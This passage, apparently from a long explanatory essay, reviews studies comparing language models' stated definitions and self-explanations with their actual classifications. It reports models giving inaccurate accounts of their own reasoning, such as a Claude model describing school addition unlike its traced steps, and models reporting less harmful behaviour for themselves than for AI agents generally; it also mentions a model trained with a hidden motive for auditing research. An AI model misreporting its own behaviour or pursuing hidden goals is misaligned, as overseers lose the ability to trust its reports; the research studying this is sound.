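The training rewards descriptions that help with reconstruction, and these are not always true. Anthropic reports that the descriptions sometimes mention phrases that weren't in the text, and advises reading them for their general themes. Each description also covers only a single moment. It might show that a model is treating an animal as a tiger, but a definition would have to specify how the model would treat every other animal.

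Anthropic also tested the method on a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive, so the correct answer was known, as it was with Reber's artificial grammars. The motive caused dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Without access to the training data, an investigator with other interpretability tools identified the motive less than 3 per cent of the time. With the written descriptions, the rate rose to 12 to 15 per cent.

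## When a language model states a definition, does it classify by it?

Researchers can also ask a language model for a definition, and most models will define a haiku or a zero-sum game correctly. But their training text contains many definitions, so a model may be reciting one that has nothing to do with how it classifies things. To find out, researchers have to compare the model's definitions with its classifications.

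### Defining a haiku and recognising one

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, compared how well seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined concepts with how well they used them. They tested 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models gave correct definitions 94.2 per cent of the time. For each concept a model defined correctly, it then had to classify examples, write new ones and edit existing ones.

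The title refers to Potemkin villages, impressive facades with nothing behind them. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to rhyme when writing in it, and then correctly answered that its words didn't rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues think no human would give this combination of answers.

Their argument starts from the reason exams work for people, which is that people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will define haikus wrongly and also write them wrongly. Let f*(x) be 1 if x is a valid definition or example of a concept, and 0 if it isn't. A set of questions S is a good test for people if, for any interpretation f that a person might have:

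if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

Mancoridis and colleagues treat stating a correct definition as a test of this kind. For them, a model that passes but still misuses the concept must misunderstand it in a way that people don't.

The models failed often:

| Task | Published failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying examples | 0.55 | 27.5% |
| Writing examples | 0.40 | 40% |
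| Editing examples | 0.40 | 40% |

The published rate for classification is twice the share of wrong answers, so that a model that guesses scores 1. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, complains that this makes the numbers look bigger. (The post then halves all three rates, although Mancoridis and colleagues had doubled only the first.)

The post's more serious objection is that the premise about people is false. Students memorise definitions for exams without being able to use them, and many people can give examples of something they can't define. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but they didn't test any people on the tasks, so the human failure rate is unknown. It is surely not zero, since even Allen and Brooks's participants, who knew a perfect rule, sometimes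 misclassified misleading lookalikes.

Some of the tasks also tested much more than the concept. To show that it understood Pareto optimality, a model might have to write a three-by-three table of payoffs with exactly four Pareto optimal outcomes and no repeated numbers. One printed requirement, for a symmetric game in which no number appears twice across both players' payoffs, seems impossible to meet, because two players who choose the same action in a symmetric game must get the same payoff. Gemini 2.0 failed to write a valid example for any of the game theory concepts, but failed for only 18 per cent of the psychological biases.

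Classification is a fairer test, and it showed the opposite pattern. All seven models classified examples more accurately in game theory, where the definitions are exact, than in psychological biases. DeepSeek-R1 misclassified about 9 per cent of the game theory examples and 41 per cent of the bias examples. The bias examples were posts by Reddit users who wondered whether they were overreacting, and the right answer was the majority view of three psychologists. Someone who can correctly define the spotlight effect, the tendency to overestimate how much other people notice you, still needs a lot of judgement to decide whether such a post shows it. So the models may classify less accurately than they define partly because some definitions don't settle the cases.

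Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether models' answers were consistent. They had nine models write examples and non-examples of each concept, then asked each model separately whether its own examples qualified. GPT-4o's answers were inconsistent about 32 per cent of the time, compared with only 2 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.5 per cent for o3-mini, both trained to reason at length before answering. McCloskey and Glucksberg's students also reversed many of their judgements, but mostly about doubtful items such as bookends, whereas GPT-4o's inconsistent answers were about examples it had produced itself.

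*CORE* (2025) reports that when researchers asked models about the central concept of a mathematics exercise the models had just failed, in most cases they recited the definition correctly. Mathematics teachers will have met students like this, so here the parallel with people seems closer than Mancoridis and colleagues suggest.

### When the definition is on the page

In these tests, a model classifies examples without seeing a definition unless it writes one out first. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, tested more recent models on 1,244 questions that included a definition giving a familiar word a new meaning. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra followed the new meaning in 95.0 per cent of them and GPT-6-astra in 99.8 per cent, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in only 63.0 per cent.

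When Wu and Xiao removed the new meaning, both GPT models went back to the usual one about 98 per cent of the time. Because removing the definition changed the models' answers, this is good evidence that it had been guiding those answers as well as matching them. Tobia's experiment with dictionaries provided similar evidence about people.

The same models often made mistakes when they needed a definition and didn't have it. One distribution contract, for example, defines "Trademarks" as only the names listed in an exhibit. Another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. Given only that clause, GPT-5.6-terra wrongly answered that the distributor must report use of a similar name that wasn't on the list. It answered correctly once it was given the definition. A definition can easily be missing in practice, because many systems give a model only a few passages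 from a long document. In Wu and Xiao's tests with contracts, those passages included the relevant definition only 29 to 44 per cent of the time.

They also invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, to control how far each word's meaning departed from the usual one. Without definitions, GPT-6-astra was wrong on 36.5 per cent of questions about common words with a new meaning, 12.7 per cent about invented words, and 4.2 per cent about words with their usual meaning. A missing definition is easier to notice when the word is unfamiliar, because there is no ordinary meaning to assume in its place.

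Repeating a question or checking the model's stated confidence did little to reveal these mistakes. On 41 per cent of the questions it got wrong, DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same wrong answer in all ten further attempts. Its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right from wrong answers about redefined common words. Asking the model for its own definition of the word hardly improved its accuracy, which was 69.9 per cent with no definition, 70.8 per cent with its own, and 96.6 per cent with the real one.

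People who read only the reporting clause would presumably make the same mistake about the trademarks. But a lawyer would notice the capital letter and turn to the definitions, and Wu and Xiao didn't let the models search the rest of the document.

The right definition fixed only about half of the errors in real contracts. GPT-5.6-terra's accuracy rose from 78.7 to 84.0 per cent, but with the definition it got 83 questions wrong that it had answered correctly without it. Contract definitions often refer to other clauses or exhibits, so they don't always supply an exact rule. Some of the remaining errors may also be mistakes in the answer key. A model had drafted most of the answers, and when one of the researchers checked 27 questions, including many that other models had disagreed about, 14 were invalid or unsupported by the source.

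### Judging a definition

Wittgenstein suggested that if people had an unformulated definition in mind, they should recognise it when they heard it. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, tried something similar with language models. They took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a faulty version of each, either by deleting a phrase or by replacing words with related ones. They expected models to accept the correct definitions and miss many of the faults, but mostly found the reverse:

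| Model | Correct definitions accepted | Faulty definitions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 74.6% | 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.8% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 33.2% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 32.9% | 10.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 16.3% | 3.8% |

Most of the models rejected most of the definitions they were given. A model that rejected everything would catch every faulty definition, so their success at catching these means less than it seems. But every model accepted correct definitions at least twice as often as faulty ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent.

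The prompt that Ejaz and colleagues print asks whether "this technical definition" is correct but doesn't name the term. If the models saw nothing else, they had to guess which term it defined, and rejecting the definition would often be reasonable. The models may also have applied stricter criteria than the standard's. Ejaz and colleagues read a sample of the reasons that GPT-5.2, with reasoning switched on, gave for rejecting correct definitions, and judged 62 per cent of them accurate but too strict. For most of the other models, nearly all the reasons in such cases were mistaken or made up.

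The faulty definitions that models accepted are more revealing. The standard defines standby redundancy as the use of spare elements that stay inoperative "until a failure occurs in a primary element". Ejaz and colleagues deleted "in a primary element". GPT-5.2 accepted the shortened version, but its explanation described the spare as starting up when the primary element fails. It had restored the deleted phrase without noting the omission. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted about half of the definitions with a deleted phrase, but only 17 per cent of those with replaced words.

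*One Scale, Four Texts* (2026) examines the same habit with published schemes for grading eye disease, some of which have gaps. The English scheme, for example, gives no retinopathy grade for a finding called hard exudate. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next gave hard exudate one grade when it answered directly and a different one when it reasoned first. When the model was told to read the text literally, reasoning made it less likely to fill the gap without saying so on 23 of 40 such items, and more likely on one. Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in most of the gaps even when it reasoned.

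People do this too, for example when they read a dictionary's definition of a tiger. That makes short definitions useful, but it also means someone who is given a definition and classifies correctly may be getting part of the rule from somewhere else.

### Can a model state its own rule?

In all these tests the definition came from a textbook, a contract or a standard. Other researchers have asked whether a model can describe the rule behind its own judgements. In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) gave models five-word strings labelled "True" or "False" according to a simple rule, such as "contains the word 'lizard'". For the three kinds of rule that each model applied best, GPT-4 could state the rule 72 per cent of the time, but GPT-3 only 7 per cent.

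After further training, GPT-3 followed each of ten rules more than 90 per cent of the time, even with misspellings and other tricks. In 200 attempts, it never correctly stated the rule it was following. Training it on correct explanations barely helped, and it still failed every time on seven of the ten rules. This gap between following a rule and stating it is much wider than the one in chick sexers, who could at least say that they looked for something round.

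When a model states a rule that fits its classifications, that doesn't prove it used the rule. Sherburn and colleagues note that a model could be checking for either "lizard" or a made-up word such as "zyrpluk", and on ordinary text nobody could distinguish this from checking for "lizard" alone. To show that a model uses the rule it states, researchers need to look inside it. When Jack Lindsey and colleagues asked a Claude model how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one. This description fitted its answer but not the internal steps the researchers had traced, in which the model estimated the total and worked out the last digit separately.

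*Self-Interpretability* (2025) reports more success. Researchers trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to choose between things such as flats, loans and holidays, using randomly chosen weights for their features, so that natural light might count for a lot in a flat and quiet for little. The models could then report the weights accurately, and further training improved their reports, including those about choices they hadn't been specially trained to make. They were following a weighted sum, like Hampton's formula for sports. People's knowledge of their own weights was patchy in Hampton and Passanisi's study, so the models may be better than people at this. No experiment has given both the same task, though.

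The random weights matter because a model might otherwise describe itself correctly just by knowing how such models usually behave. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) suggests that this is common. It compared models' descriptions of how they would behave with how they behaved. Other models' descriptions of themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own description did, with scores of 0.35 and 0.24. Models also reported less harmful behaviour for themselves than they predicted for AI agents in general. Much of what people say about their reasons could also come from common knowledge, in their case about why people do things. But nobody could guess randomly chosen weights from common knowledge, so the trained GPT-4o models must have had some access to what they had learned.

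### How red is a red apple?

In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) gave people and models the same task. The researchers coloured in part of a line drawing and asked what colour the object was. They also asked how much of an object must be a certain colour before one should call it that colour. The answer is an exact rule, such as "at least 50 per cent", so the researchers could check whether each participant followed it.

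GPT-5-mini broke its own rule in nearly 60 per cent of cases when the object had a familiar colour. In one case, it set a threshold of 50 per cent and described the apple in the drawing as mostly white, but still answered "red". Four of the five models sometimes named the object's usual colour even when the drawing contained no colour. For plain shapes, which have no usual colour, the models' judgements were much like people's.

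The 173 human participants weren't influenced by an object's usual colour, but they didn't follow their stated rules exactly. Those who stated a rule at the start set an average threshold of 60 per cent but began to call objects coloured at about 33 per cent. For those who stated it at the end, the figures were 52 and about 26 per cent. Nemitz and colleagues think people do follow their rule but overestimate how much of the drawing is coloured in. Both figures were lower in the second group, which supports this, although averages for two groups can't show that each person was following their own rule. This explanation doesn't work for the models, because they could estimate the coloured area accurately.

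So a person's stated rule can be a poor guide to their answers even if they are following it, because they may misjudge whether its condition is met. GPT-5-mini, by contrast, had both the rule and the measurement, but what it knew about apples overrode them. This is closer to what happened to Allen and Brooks's participants, whose memories interfered with their rule.

The models' rules also changed with the picture. As more of the drawing was coloured, Qwen3.5-9B's stated threshold rose from 30 per cent to over 60. If a model had been reporting a fixed definition of "red", its threshold should have stayed the same. People's thresholds also depended on when they were asked, but much less.

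### Written policies and labelled cases

Companies that use AI to sort messages or customers' requests must choose between giving it a written policy and training it on labelled cases. A written rule is usually much better when there are only a few cases. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026) tested 16 models on working out concepts from one positive example and a few negative ones. Ten of them scored between 0.46 and 0.69 even when they were given descriptions of the examples instead of pictures. When given the rule, all but the smallest model applied it almost perfectly, scoring at least 0.98.

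A model that seems to have worked out a rule may also apply it unreliably. In the puzzles of *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), a model has to work out how one pattern turns into another, then apply the same change to ten new patterns. Qwen3.5-27B got at least one of the ten right in 93 per cent of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23 per cent. Where it got only some right, it might have found the right rule but misapplied it, or found a slightly different rule that worked for only some of the patterns.

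Models can do better with more examples and feedback. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) gave language models the task that Piantadosi and colleagues had given people, with rules such as "same shape as a yellow object". The best language models fitted people's pattern of learning at least as well as a model that searches through explicit logical rules. Their predictions about what people had inferred also differed from that model's, so they probably weren't just carrying out the same search in another form. The parallel with people is quite close here, but it doesn't settle whether people or language models have a formula in mind.

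In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that read a policy and reason about whether a piece of content breaks it. Users can change the policy without retraining the models. But OpenAI acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples could still be more accurate.

Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned*, measured when reasoning about a policy is worthwhile. Their model, a Korean assistant for companies, had to choose one of seven actions, such as answering a customer, looking something up or refusing. They first tried to get correct answers by having two commercial models label cases based on real laws and company policies, but the two often disagreed. On 348 cases meant to test whether to answer directly or look something up, the labelling models chose the lookup only three times.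 Han and colleagues concluded that they had imagined a boundary that the cases didn't contain.

They therefore wrote an exact definition themselves, as a program that checks conditions in a fixed order, such as whether the request is prohibited and whether a fact is missing, and chooses exactly one action. Other models then turned the program's conditions into ordinary written policies and requests, and the assistant received only these.

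The assistant always had the policy in front of it, but sometimes it reasoned before choosing and sometimes it had to choose at once:

| Test | Choosing at once | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Policies like those in its training | 94.1% | 93.5% |
| New policies | 70.7% | 88.0% |

On familiar kinds of policy, the assistant seems to have learned what it needed from labelled cases, and reasoning brought no measurable improvement. On new kinds, reasoning improved its results by 17.3 percentage points. Experienced people also tend to decide familiar cases quickly and go back to the rule book for strange ones.

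Han and colleagues then gave the assistant extra labelled cases near particular boundaries, such as the one between two similar actions. When it answered without reasoning, its accuracy was 17.5 points higher at one boundary and 20 points higher at another than that of a version given the same amount of random training data. They found no clear improvement at a third boundary that the extra cases didn't cover, so the assistant had learned those two boundaries without getting better at finding boundaries in general. Reasoning also seemed to help less after this training, which suggests that labelled cases can partly replace it, but that result wasn't reliable when other models reworded the test.

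Reasoning was also slower and less consistent. On familiar policies, the assistant typically took about nine seconds to reason and answer, but less than a tenth of a second to choose immediately. After a restart, it chose a different action in 3 per cent of cases when it reasoned and 0.3 per cent when it didn't. A company with a stable policy and plenty of labelled cases can therefore save a lot of time by skipping the reasoning, but one that rewrites its policy every month probably can't.
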